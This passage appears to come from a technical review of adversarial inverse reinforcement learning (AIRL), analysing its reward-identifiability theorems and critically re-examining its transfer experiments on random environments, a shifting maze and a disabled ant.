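Theorem 5.2 states that if a reward r′(s, a, s′) is disentangled for all dynamics, then r′ depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues' proof uses the three-state world, where a reward moved from the states onto the actions fails after the swap. This shows that one action-dependent reward fails, but the theorem requires *every* reward that depends on the action or the next state to fail under some dynamics.

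Potential shaping is a counterexample to the claim that a reward must be state-only to stay correct under all dynamics. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on s′, but Ng, Harada and Russell prove that it has the same optimal policies as r under all dynamics. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for soft optimality. Fu and colleagues cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues in their background discussion, although it already implies this counterexample.

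The theorem does hold for rewards r′(s, a) on states and actions. If all the actions in a state lead to the same next state, a soft-optimal agent with a state-only true reward chooses among them uniformly. An agent trained on r′ chooses in proportion to exp r′(s, a), so the two agents can agree only if r′(s, a) is the same for every action in that state.

AIRL's standard recipe transfers g to the target environment and discards h. But when g depends only on the state, f is g plus potential shaping, so f and g have the same optimal policy under any dynamics if the discount factor is unchanged. This is true even if h is badly wrong, because any function of the state can serve as a potential. f is therefore correct in exactly the environments where g is correct, and both are wrong in the two-state world.

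There are still practical reasons to discard h. It approximates the value function of the source environment, so it rewards steps towards states that were valuable there. After a wall has moved, h may draw an agent towards the old route early in training, although the optimal policy is still correct. When a time limit stops an episode at step T, the shaping terms also leave a remainder of γᵀh(s_T). With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the agent receives 37% of the value of h at its last state. Skalse and colleagues avoid the same problem at true terminal states by requiring the potential to be zero there.

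None of this helps if the g in f depends on the action, because g can then still encode the source dynamics.

### The rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace the decomposability condition with one about a matrix. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent moves from each state to each other state when it follows the expert's policy, so that P averages over the expert's actions. If there are |S| states and I is the identity matrix, their condition is

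rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The rank of P − I is its number of linearly independent rows. It is always less than |S|, because each row of P sums to 1, so each row of P − I sums to zero. In Markov chain terms, the condition means that wherever the expert starts, it ends up in the same set of states and never leaves it.

Their derivation starts from the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1. They write φ(s) for r′(s) − r(s) and average both sides over the expert's actions to get φ = (γP − I)u, where φ and u are vectors with one entry per state. They then argue that, as γ approaches 1, the rank condition allows only constant u, which would make φ constant too.

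To support replacing the decomposability condition, Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent never leaves the first or third state, and from the second it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. The second state links all three, so decomposability holds. But P − I, where P is the transition matrix, has rank 1, and the new condition requires rank 2. They conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward in this example.

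Whether they are right depends on information that P does not contain. Suppose the second state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert takes each a third of the time. If the expert is soft-optimal, the three next states must have equal values. If each state also offers the same number of actions, the three must have equal rewards, so the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. Now suppose instead that every action in the second state leads to each of those three states with probability one third. The demonstrations then provide no information about the reward. Both environments have the same P, so no condition on P can distinguish them.

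The two-state world shows the opposite error, in which the rank condition holds but the demonstrations don't determine the reward. Every entry of its P is 1/2, so P − I has rank 1, which equals |S| − 1, but the demonstrations fit every state-only reward. The original three-state world with S, A and B also satisfies the condition, because the expert keeps circulating among all three states, but the reward in S can change relative to those in A and B and still fit the demonstrations.

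Before averaging over actions, the equation requires E[u(s′)] to be the same for every action in a state, and this constraint identifies the reward. Averaging removes the constraint and leaves one equation per state, which only relates each φ to its u. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I has full rank, so every φ, constant or not, has its own u. The derivation reaches a constant u by solving (γP − I)u = 0, but setting the left side to zero assumes that r′ already equals r.

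Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the same condition as necessary and sufficient, and ask whether realistic environments meet it. Their version also works with ordinary optimal policies. They assume that Q-functions with the same optimal policy differ only by a function of the state, but the example of 10 and 7 against 10 and 0 contradicts this.

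Since nobody can observe P in a complex environment, they model it as random. Each row comes from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to drawing an independent exponential random number for each possible next state and dividing by the total so that the row sums to 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks different directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. They prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0 and all the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). P − I therefore has rank |S| − 1 with high probability, so the condition holds with a wide margin.

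This is because a row with many random entries is close to uniform. Subtracting the identity from a nearly uniform matrix gives a matrix that removes the constant part of a function and changes little else except the sign. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to environments with a few obstacles, where some entries of P are zero. In their simulated maze, however, the singular values drifted further from 1 as the barriers became wider. They infer that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's framework.

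The theorem alone does not support that inference. In the random model the agent can jump from any state to any other, but in a maze it can reach only neighbouring states. In a corridor of 900 cells where the agent steps left or right with equal probability, and stays put when it would hit an end wall, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.000006. The rank condition still holds, but only by a very small margin.

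A more basic problem is that a random model of P does not specify how the actions differ. If every action in a state has the same random row, the rank condition holds as the theorem predicts, but the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. The random-matrix idea would make more sense if it applied to each action separately. If two actions have independently drawn rows, Cao and colleagues' condition holds with probability 1, because the differences between the rows are unconstrained except that they sum to zero. With 900 states, however, the average next-state values of the two actions would typically differ by only about 5% of the spread of values across states, so the expert's preferences would be weak.

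### How much one environment can determine

Cao and colleagues use a count to explain why restricting the reward helps. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward on states and actions has 64 unknown numbers. The expert's policy supplies 48 independent facts, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 16 numbers free, one per state, which correspond exactly to the choice of value function. A state-only reward has only 16 unknowns for the same 48 facts. Such counting can mislead, because in the two-state world the equations exist but none of them constrains anything.

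Because there are more facts than unknowns, a state-only reward may also fail to fit the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that one fits if and only if some value function explains every ratio between action probabilities through the next states alone. If two actions in a state have identical consequences but the expert takes one of them 80% of the time, no state-only reward can explain that preference. The true reward must then depend on the action, perhaps because one action takes more effort. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise, which picks the value function that makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible.

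Skalse and colleagues caution that the state-only restriction is more than a simplification. Any task can be rewritten so that its reward depends only on the state, by adding extra states that record what has just happened, but an observer of the expert may have no data on those states. Assuming that the reward depends only on the observed states is then a claim about the expert, which may be false. Skalse and colleagues also show that demonstrations reveal the policy only in states the expert can reach, so they do not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. But Theorem 5.1 assumes the correct policy in every state.

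A task with a fixed horizon can reveal information about the reward that a never-ending task does not. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) examines which environments let an observer identify the reward. According to Cao and colleagues, its analysis covers deterministic environments with a fixed horizon and a reward that does not change over time. On the last step, a soft-optimal expert has no future to consider, so its action frequencies reveal how the immediate rewards in that state compare. One step earlier, it also weighs the value of the next state. Comparing its choices at the two times therefore separates the immediate reward from future value, and earlier steps bring in more distant states.

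Cao and colleagues' extended result covers environments with random transitions and rewards that depend on the action. In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, so the expert has a choice only at A. The decomposability condition fails because no state leads both to A and to another state, and with an infinite horizon the expert's policy does not determine even a state-only reward. With a horizon of seven steps, the expert's time-dependent policy determines the whole reward up to a constant.

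The example works because the loops A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, which have no common factor greater than 1. A deadline would not help in the world of S, A and B, where every loop has an even length, or in the two-state world, where the expert tosses a coin at every step. AIRL in its current form could not use a deadline, because its discriminator has no input for the time remaining.

A single environment identifies the reward only partially, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the compatible rewards and gives finite-sample guarantees for estimating it. More demonstrations from the same source improve this estimate, but they cannot show that the expert had the selected reward. If the expert's reward was different, the difference may show up in a target environment with different dynamics.

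## What did the random-environment and shifting-maze tests show?

In both tests, a new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on AIRL's state-action reward did little better than chance in the random environments and did not reliably reach the goal in the shifting maze.

Researchers usually evaluate an IRL method by training an agent on the learned reward in the same environment where they learned it. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine compare this to testing on the training set. A reward learned in a laboratory may have to work in a home.

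### Random environments with 16 states

The first test uses environments small enough to solve exactly. Each has 16 states and 4 actions, and Fu and colleagues drew the transition matrices at random. The agent always starts in state 1 and earns a reward of 1 for any action it takes in state 0. The true reward therefore depends only on the state, as the theorems require.

Fu and colleagues computed the policies with soft value iteration, which starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equation until the values converge. The method uses the transition probabilities directly, so the agent does not have to explore. A bad policy is therefore due to the reward, not the agent's training.

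"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests AIRL with a separate reward for each state (16 numbers) and with a separate reward for each state and action (64 numbers). State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, apart from a constant that the paper subtracts before plotting. State-action AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. The paper then changes the transition matrix and solves for a new policy under each reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the state-action reward was only slightly better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

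If the learned table is exactly the expert's soft advantage, every state has a soft value of 0, so it makes no difference where an action leads. A new agent with the same entropy weight will then repeat the expert's action probabilities under any dynamics, which would explain the poor result.

In a newly drawn environment, the expert's old policy has no particular tendency to lead to state 0, so on average it should do about as well as chance.

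Fu and colleagues show the returns only as curves and don't say whether an action always leads to the same next state. If it does, their theorem about AIRL applies whenever all 16 states are linked. By a rough calculation, about three in four such environments would meet that condition, and most of the others would fail it because they have a state that no action leads to. If the outcomes are random, the theorem does not apply, and recovering the true reward goes beyond what it guarantees.

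The paper also gives no entropy weight for this test. Suppose each action could lead to any of the 16 states, with probabilities drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution. The best of the four actions would then reach state 0 about 13% of the time, compared with 6% for an average action. With an entropy weight of 1, a soft-optimal agent would choose the best action only about 27% of the time, so even an agent trained on the true reward would barely beat a random policy. To produce a clear gap between the optimal and random policies, the test must have used a smaller entropy weight or transitions that favour a few next states.

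### The maze with a moving wall

In the second test, the agent steers a point mass through a flat maze from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with a wall in between. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test maze, so an agent that repeats its old route gets stuck.

Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, recorded its demonstrations in the training maze and hid the reward from the IRL methods. They trained a new policy in the test maze on each learned reward. For comparison, they ran a GAIL policy from the training maze in the test maze without retraining it, and trained an oracle on the true reward in the test maze. The table gives mean scores over five runs, where higher is better.

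| Method | What the reward depends on | Mean score in the test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True reward | −8.45 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 |
| GAIL, copied policy | No reward | −29.9 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 |

State-only AIRL closed about 98% of the gap between the copied policy and the oracle. Fu and colleagues report that it was the only learning method whose agent consistently reached the goal.

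The GAIL policy fails because it still goes left. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which reuses the maze, notes that policies for the training version run into the wall in the test version. Unlike every other policy in the table, the GAIL policy gets no training in the test maze, so its score is little evidence of how well a reward transfers.

The agent with AIRL's state-action reward trained in the test maze, but the reward encouraged it to take the old route. It scored only 1.3 points below the copied policy, roughly what we would expect if training on an advantage amounts to copying the expert.

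GAN-GCL scored lowest, and making its reward state-only did not help. A state-only reward is useful only if the method can learn a good one, and Fu and colleagues say that GAN-GCL learns poorly even in the original task. But they report no scores for the training maze, so we can't tell from the table whether the reward was bad from the start or failed to transfer.

### The plotted reward

Fu and colleagues also plotted the state-only reward over the maze and observed that it contains little shaping. This matters because the value of a position in the training maze depends on where the wall is. A position just in front of the wall's right-hand end is near the goal in a straight line, but its value is low because the agent has to go all the way back to the left to get around the wall. If part of the value function had ended up in g, the learned reward would discourage the agent from going where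 the test maze requires it to go.

Fu and colleagues say on the project page that the lack of shaping lets the reward work wherever the wall is placed, but they tested only one new position.

There may be another reason for the lack of shaping. In the appendix, Fu and colleagues state that for the continuous tasks, g was a linear function and h a two-layer neural network. They don't list the inputs to g. If the inputs were only the coordinates of the point mass, g could slope towards the goal but could not represent a detour round a wall. In that case, the reward could not have encoded the left-hand route, whatever AIRL did. Such a reward also has no peak at the goal, so an agent would earn more by moving past it unless something stopped it there.

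A linear g could also have helped on the right-hand side of the maze. An expert that always goes left provides few or no demonstrations on that side, so the reward there depends on how g extrapolates from other places, and a linear function extrapolates in a straight line.

The appendix makes no exception for the state-action version. A linear reward on state and action could include a fixed bonus for pushing left, which would be enough to mislead the agent in the test maze. But it could not represent the expert's full advantage, so the copying argument would apply only loosely to the maze.

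### Five runs without a spread

Fu and colleagues report means without any measure of how much the runs varied. The state-action AIRL mean of −31.2 could include a successful run, since four runs at −36.8 and one at −8.8 would produce it. All five state-only AIRL runs probably reached the goal. If one had scored −30, the other four would have needed to average about −3.5 to produce the mean of −8.82, and that is far better than the oracle's −8.45. The difference of 0.37 between state-only AIRL and the oracle is too small to interpret without knowing how much the runs varied.

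Fu and colleagues also don't say whether they learned a new reward for each run or trained all five policies on the same reward. If the policies shared one reward, the table shows that AIRL *can* learn a transferable reward in this maze, but not how often it does.

The paper reports choosing hyperparameters, such as the entropy weight of 1.0 for the maze, by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. It does not state which score was used to compare them. If the search used scores from the test maze, it relied on information that someone with only demonstrations would lack.

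Later reruns of the maze test gave mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) reports a score of −8.07 ± 0.50 for state-only AIRL over five trials, against −4.98 ± 0.29 for the expert. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports −22.7, against −6.59 for the true reward. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an off-policy version of AIRL completed the maze, but with high variance.

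### What the maze makes easy

The goal of the maze is a place, so a reward for being at or near it depends only on the state, and AIRL loses nothing by leaving the action out of its reward function. A reward that also penalized hard pushes would be a harder test, because a state-only function can't express that penalty exactly. Fu and colleagues give no formula for the maze's true reward, but any such penalty must be small, since an agent that ignored it scored almost as well as the oracle.

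The change in dynamics is also mild. Away from the wall, the point mass responds to each push as it did before, and the start and goal stay where they were. In the random environments, by contrast, a new transition matrix can change the outcome of every action. The maze tests whether a reward still works after one route closes and another opens. (Zhang and colleagues have since tested transfer between mazes with other structural changes.)

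The maze test also doesn't show that a reward has to be state-only to transfer. When g depends only on the state, AIRL's full f differs from g only by potential shaping, so f should transfer just as well. One could check this by training a new agent on f, with h included, after moving the wall. Fu and colleagues compare just state-only and state-action rewards.

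## What happened when two of the ant's legs were disabled?

After Fu, Luo and Levine disabled the ant's two front legs, an agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl forward. It scored 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 that the oracle reached by training on the true reward. With every other method in the comparison, the ant failed to move forward. This is a weaker success than in the maze, where state-only AIRL came within half a point of the oracle. The lower score could come from a flawed reward or from poor training on a sound one, and the paper does not determine which.

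### The body and the injury

The ant is a standard test for reinforcement learning on simulated bodies. The stock version in Gym, a toolkit of reinforcement learning environments, has a torso and four legs of two segments each. The agent applies a torque at each of eight joints. The task is to travel in one fixed direction, to the right in Fu and colleagues' pictures, whichever way the torso faces.

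As in the maze, Fu and colleagues took the demonstrations from an expert trained on the true reward, this time with the intact ant. The expert ran sideways. For the target environment, they shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs, so it had to change its gait a great deal to move.

The GAIL policy ran on the injured ant without retraining. This is possible only if the injured ant has the same list of observations and torques as the intact one, so the policy must still output torques for the front legs, even if they have little effect. In the terms of the theorems, the true reward stays the same and only the dynamics change. But disabling the legs changes the dynamics much more than moving a wall in the maze does. All four legs help hold up the torso, so a torque that helped move the intact ant to the right may now have a quite different effect.

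### What the ant earns reward for

Fu and colleagues' theorems about state-only rewards apply to the ant only if its true reward depends on the state alone. Their paper gives no formula for that reward, and the ant was probably not the standard one. Qureshi and colleagues, who reran the test, released *inverse rl*, an adaptation of Fu and colleagues' code that learns a reward on the ant and then transfers it to the disabled ant. In *NotImplementedError with CustomGymEnv ('CustomAnt-v0')*, the user lnj0532 (2019) posted an error trace from this adaptation, in which the program loads a custom ant that applies each action for five physics steps, as Gym's ant does.

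The standard ant still shows what such a reward usually contains. The default sizes below are for torques between −1 and 1 and come from *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, which implements the same body in the MushroomRL reinforcement learning library.

| Term | Default size per step | Can a state-only reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | +1 for each metre per second | Yes, if the agent observes its velocity or position |
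| Survival bonus | +1 while the torso's height is between 0.2 and 1.0 | Yes |
| Torque cost | −0.5 times the sum of the squared torques, so −4 at most | No |
| Contact cost (optional) | −0.042 at most | Roughly, if the agent observes contact forces |

Forward speed looks as if it depends on the next state, because Gym measures it as the distance covered during a step, divided by the length of the step. But one can rewrite it. If x_t is the ant's position along the track at step t, the discounted sum of its progress is

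Σ γᵗ(x_{t+1} − x_t) = ((1 − γ)/γ) Σ γᵗ x_t − x₀/γ.

The last term depends only on the starting position. Rewarding the ant for each metre of progress therefore ranks policies the same way as giving it a small reward at every step in proportion to the distance it has already covered, whatever the dynamics. With γ = 0.99 and Gym's steps of 0.05 seconds, the equivalent reward is about 0.2 per step for each metre covered.

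MushroomRL's ant does not observe its position by default, so an agent would have to use velocity, which is part of the stock observation in the Farama Foundation's successor to Gym. Because velocity is part of the state and differs from progress over the next step only by a slight delay, the state-only reward that AIRL learns can come very close to the true forward term. The linear g is enough, since it only has to put a positive weight on velocity to the right.

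A state-only reward cannot represent the torque cost, because it gives the same score to two ants in the same posture at the same speed even if they use very different torques. The theorem about what AIRL recovers therefore does not strictly apply to an ant with a torque cost, although the physics is close to deterministic, as the theorem requires. How much this matters depends on the weight of the cost, and Fu and colleagues may not have used the default weight.

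Their scores suggest that some of their settings differ from the defaults. With the default settings, an ant that stood still for the full 1,000 steps would collect a survival bonus of 1,000. The oracle, which trained directly on the true reward, scored only 315.5, and it is unlikely to have missed such an easy strategy. Either the bonus was much smaller or absent, or the episodes were much shorter.

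### The scores

Each score in the table is a mean over five runs, measured with the true reward on the injured ant.

| Method | What the reward depends on | Mean score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL | State | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL, copied policy | No reward | −58.8 |

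Fu and colleagues report that the alternatives to state-only AIRL "fail to move forward at all". The three agents that retrained on other learned rewards scored within 3.4 points of each other, too close to rank without a measure of spread. If the true reward had no survival bonus, an ant that lay still and applied no torque would score about zero. In that case, all four alternatives did slightly worse than doing nothing, either by wasting effort or by drifting the wrong way.

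State-action AIRL failed in the same way as in the maze. It imitated the expert well on the intact ant, but its reward was useless on the disabled one, as one would expect if the reward mostly encoded which torques the expert used in each posture.

GAN-GCL reached only about 30% of the expert's score on the intact ant, so it had little to transfer. With two legs disabled, restricting its reward to the state raised its score by just 1.4 points.

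### A new way of walking

The ant's gait is better evidence than its score that the reward carried over. In the paper, Fu and colleagues write that the injured ant turns to face forward and crawls with its two hind legs, which would push the torso and the disabled front legs ahead of them. On their project page, they write instead that it has to "turn around and crawl backwards", in which case the hind legs would go first and pull the rest along. In both descriptions, the ant turns its body and then moves on the two legs that still work.

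No demonstration contained this behaviour. The expert had four working legs and always ran side-on, so an agent that imitated its postures or torques would have had no reason to turn. The side-on posture can't have added much to the state-only reward, or the ant would have kept it. A reward for the torso's velocity to the right fits what happened, because that reward would be the same whichever way the torso pointed.

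The pictures and video show one example of the gait. Fu and colleagues don't say how many of the five runs found it.

### A flawed reward, or poor training?

The 41% figure depends on the baseline. Measured from the copied GAIL policy's score of −58.8, state-only AIRL closed about 51% of the gap to the oracle. The same calculation gave 98% in the maze. By either measure, state-only AIRL fell well short of the oracle on the disabled ant.

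Some of the loss may be unrelated to the injury. In Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmark, which used the intact ant, AIRL scored 1,089.3 with a state-only reward and 1,238.6 with a state-action reward. The gap was much larger on the half-cheetah, where the scores were 891.9 and 1,839.8, but the choice of reward made little difference on the pendulum and a simulated swimmer. These scores belong to policies trained alongside the classifier, with the shaping term h still in place, so they don't measure how good g is alone, but they do show that the state-only form fits some of these tasks poorly even when nothing has changed. A torque penalty in the true reward would cause such a misfit, and a linear g that is too simple for the task might also cause one.

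A missing torque penalty could also explain the gap on the injured ant. The oracle outscored state-only AIRL by 185 points, or 0.185 per step over a 1,000-step episode. At the stock penalty weight of 0.5, random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on each of the eight torques would lower the score by that much. The oracle learns to suppress such noise because its reward penalizes it. An agent trained on a state-only reward has no such penalty, and its entropy bonus encourages the noise. So the AIRL-trained ant could have crawled as fast as the oracle's and still scored 130. If the weight in Fu and colleagues' ant was a tenth of the stock one, the same noise would account for only about 18 points, and most of the gap would have to come from a difference in speed.

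The learned reward may also have included incidental features of the healthy ant's movement. Every demonstration combined high speed with a particular torso height and range of joint angles, so the classifier cannot separate the expert's goal from the features that accompanied it. A weight on torso height, for example, would do no harm in the source environment but could hold back an ant that has to drag part of its body along the ground. The disabled ant also spends its time in postures that the expert never adopted, where the value of g is an extrapolation.

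The other explanation is that g was good enough but the new agent failed to make full use of it. Training from scratch on an adversarially learned reward is generally difficult, and a crawling gait on two legs is also hard to find by trial and error, because the ant has to turn first and gains almost no speed while turning. The oracle had to solve the same problem with the true reward, so 315.5 may not be the best an injured ant can do. If some oracle runs also got stuck, the 41% overstates how close AIRL came to the best possible score.

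Adding up the learned reward (with the entropy bonus) along the oracle's runs and the AIRL-trained ant's runs on the injured body would help to tell the explanations apart. If the oracle's runs have the higher total, a better policy existed under the learned reward and the optimiser failed to find it. If the AIRL-trained ant's runs have the higher total, the optimiser worked and the reward is at fault. One could also start a new agent from the oracle's policy, train it on g, and see whether it keeps crawling well or gets worse. Fu and colleagues report neither experiment.

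They conclude that AIRL "can learn disentangled rewards" that cope with large changes even in complex environments, where the true reward is hard to recover exactly. By their own definition, a disentangled reward must have the same optimal policy as the true one, and a score of 41% can't establish that. They mention that the definition could be relaxed to allow some loss of performance, but leave this to future work. The ant experiment supports the weaker claim that the learned reward still encouraged roughly the right behaviour after the injury.

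### Five runs and one injury

As in the maze, Fu and colleagues report means without a spread. This matters more for the ant because its mean lies halfway between success and failure. If two of the five runs had failed like the state-action agent, scoring −41.4 each, the other three would have averaged about 245, or 78% of the oracle's score. Five runs that all scored close to 130 would give the same mean. The first case would suggest that the reward is fairly good but training on it is unreliable, while the second would suggest something consistently wrong, such as the missing torque cost.

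They also tested only one injury, the loss of both front legs. The standard ant's four legs are alike, so apart from rotation, the only difference between injuries to two legs is whether those legs are neighbours or diagonal opposites. The front legs are neighbours, so losing them leaves a working pair at one end, which the ant can use by turning its body. An ant that had lost two opposite legs would have one working leg on each side of its torso whichever way it turned, and would need a different gait.

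## Was transferring a copied policy a fair comparison?

The comparison showed that copying the policy fails, but it can't show how much of AIRL's lead came from the reward. In their transfer tests, Fu and colleagues ran the GAIL policy in the target environment with no further training, but trained an agent there from scratch using AIRL's reward. Retraining may therefore explain some of the gap, which is 21 points in the maze and 189 on the disabled ant.

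| Arm | Brought from the source | Trained in the target? | Reward used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Nothing | Yes | True reward |
| AIRL and GAN-GCL, state-only | Reward on the state | Yes | The learned reward |
| AIRL and GAN-GCL, state-action | Reward on state and action | Yes | The learned reward |
| GAIL | Policy | No | None |

Fu and colleagues transferred the GAIL policy directly because a converged GAIL classifier is useless as a reward. Someone who has kept only the policy can do nothing else but run it unchanged. But anyone who has run GAIL also has the demonstrations, and the AIRL arm assumes access to the target environment. With both, one could do more than run the old policy, but the paper tests none of the alternatives.

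### What the retrained failures settle

AIRL with a state-action reward was retrained in the same way as the state-only version and still failed both tests, much as the copied policy did. Retraining therefore helps little when the reward is wrong. The gap between the two AIRL versions is better evidence for the state-only reward than the gap to GAIL, because the two versions differ only in what the reward can depend on.

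A reward close to the expert's advantage mostly teaches the expert's old action choices, so the arm retrained on that reward is partly a second copied policy. Its failure shows that retraining towards the old behaviour doesn't help, but not whether an agent that starts from the old policy could adapt by training on the task.

GAN-GCL's failure settles even less, because it had little to transfer in the first place.

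### Fine-tuning the copied policy

Fine-tuning would continue training the GAIL policy in the target environment, which requires a reward. Using the true reward would show how much starting from the old policy helps, although someone with only demonstrations wouldn't have that reward. Using AIRL's g would show whether the transferred reward works better with an untrained agent or an already trained one.

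The old policy could also be a handicap. In the three-state world, the copied policy takes action a 86% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.8 in favour of what is now the wrong action. The correct policy has log-odds of 1.8 the other way, so fine-tuning has to shift the log-odds by 3.6, while an agent that starts by choosing at random has to shift them by only 1.8. The disabled ant may be a similar case, because a policy that runs sideways on four legs has to unlearn its gait before it can crawl on two. After a small change in dynamics, though, the old policy would already be nearly right.

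### Using GAIL's discriminator as a reward

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained new agents on the final GAIL discriminator. They used four simulated bodies (a hopper, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and the ant) and drew gravity for each trajectory from 20 values between 5.3 and 18. The new agents failed to learn, and did worse than the GAIL policy copied unchanged from the source environment. On this evidence, Fu and colleagues chose the stronger GAIL baseline by transferring the policy.

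Luo and colleagues found that a converged discriminator can mislead a new agent. They saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds while it trained on the half-cheetah. They also trained an agent on the true reward, recorded its behaviour as it improved, and scored that behaviour with each saved discriminator. The early discriminators could tell clumsy behaviour from the expert's, but the late ones gave behaviour with a low true reward a higher score than behaviour with a high true reward. A new agent starts out clumsy, and the final discriminator is least reliable on clumsy behaviour.

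Averaging the saved discriminators gave a reward that a half-cheetah agent could learn from under the original gravity, but not when gravity changed. Forgetting is therefore only part of the problem, and the reward also depends on the source dynamics. The full method of Luo and colleagues also removes information about the next state from the discriminator's input, and agents trained on its reward performed nearly as well as the oracle.

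Luo and colleagues measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy. AIRL's final discriminators did no better than GAIL's on this measure.

| Reward from | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 26% | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| AIRL, state-only | 57% | 29% | 56% | 61% |
| AIRL, state-action | 53% | 51% | 24% | 42% |

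I would not read this as a verdict on AIRL's theory.

The demonstrations came from a deterministic expert, but AIRL needs one that varies its actions. Fu and colleagues separated g from the rest of AIRL's discriminator, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

### Rerunning imitation in the target environment

The remaining option is to keep the demonstrations and run GAIL again after the change. The three-state world shows how this can fail. In the source, the expert takes action a 86% of the time and so reaches A 86% of the time. After the swap, a learner can match the expert's actions by usually choosing a, or its states by usually choosing b, but not both. If GAIL's classifier receives both states and actions and counts every step equally, the best compromise is to choose each action half the time. If it receives only states, the learner matches them exactly by taking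 b 86% of the time, which is the correct policy.

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, ran this kind of experiment on simulated bodies. They gave the learner one demonstration of 1,000 states, without actions, from the standard environment. The learner then trained in an environment with half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. Their baselines were GAIL with a classifier that takes single states as input, and GAIfO, a variant whose classifier takes pairs of successive states. Their method, I2L, keeps the five learner trajectories that best match the expert's states and runs AIRL against those, so it imitates actions that work in the target environment.

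| Task and change | Method | Score with no change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, double density | State-only GAIL | 5,974 | 923 |
| | GAIfO | 5,082 | −234 |
| | I2L | 5,240 | 3,975 |
| Hopper, triple friction | State-only GAIL | 2,130 | 810 |
| | GAIfO | 2,121 | 876 |
| | I2L | 2,751 | 2,084 |

Rerunning ordinary imitation can therefore fail badly even with new experience in the target. But the results vary a great deal with the change. On the ant, GAIfO scored 3,452 with no change, 3,667 at double density and 594 at half gravity. Gangwani and Peng also reran the original GAIL and AIRL with the expert's actions included, which generally did worse than I2L. They attribute this to the expert's actions having different effects under the new dynamics, as in the three-state world.

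*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) reports the same pattern on five bodies with altered density, gravity or friction. Imitation became harder as the dynamics differed more from the expert's.

These experiments don't include an agent trained on a transferred AIRL reward, so they don't show which approach is better. They do show that rerunning imitation in the new environment, at least with a method like I2L, would have been a serious competitor in Fu and colleagues' tests. The maze would be hard for it because the expert's states include the old route on the left as well as the goal. AIRL can assign the value of that route to h and discard it, but an imitator that matches states can't.

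### A GAIL policy or a cloned one

The copied policy came from GAIL rather than behavioural cloning, which probably made it a stronger baseline. GAIL trains the policy in the source environment, and the policy reached 88% of the expert's score on the intact ant. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain its failure on the disabled ant. Even a perfect copy can fail in a changed environment. When Gangwani and Peng ran the expert's own policy on an ant at half gravity, its score collapsed.

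Cloned policies can still work after milder changes. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) compared imitation methods on ants and swimmers that were heavier or lighter than the expert's or had different proportions. Behavioural cloning did reasonably well on four of the six bodies, where the agents moved less efficiently but did not fail. It could not move the heavy ant or the disabled ant. GAIL seemed the most sensitive to the change in dynamics. AIRL matched the paper's own method on the heavy and disabled swimmers, which have two torques to control, compared with the ant's eight.

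Zhang and colleagues later added a cloned policy to the transfer test, along with a random policy, which Fu and colleagues' transfer table lacks. Their best version of AIRL beat the cloned policy on all three pairs of mazes and both altered ants. But the cloned policy again ran unchanged while the AIRL agents trained in the target environment, so the comparison was still uneven.

### When nothing changes

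The benchmark in Fu and colleagues' paper that involves no transfer shows what the state-only restriction costs. The scores are means over five runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only | GAN-GCL | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 460.6 | −108.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | −670.7 | 988.4 (as printed) |
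| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −261.5 | −654.5 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | −10.6 | −11.5 |

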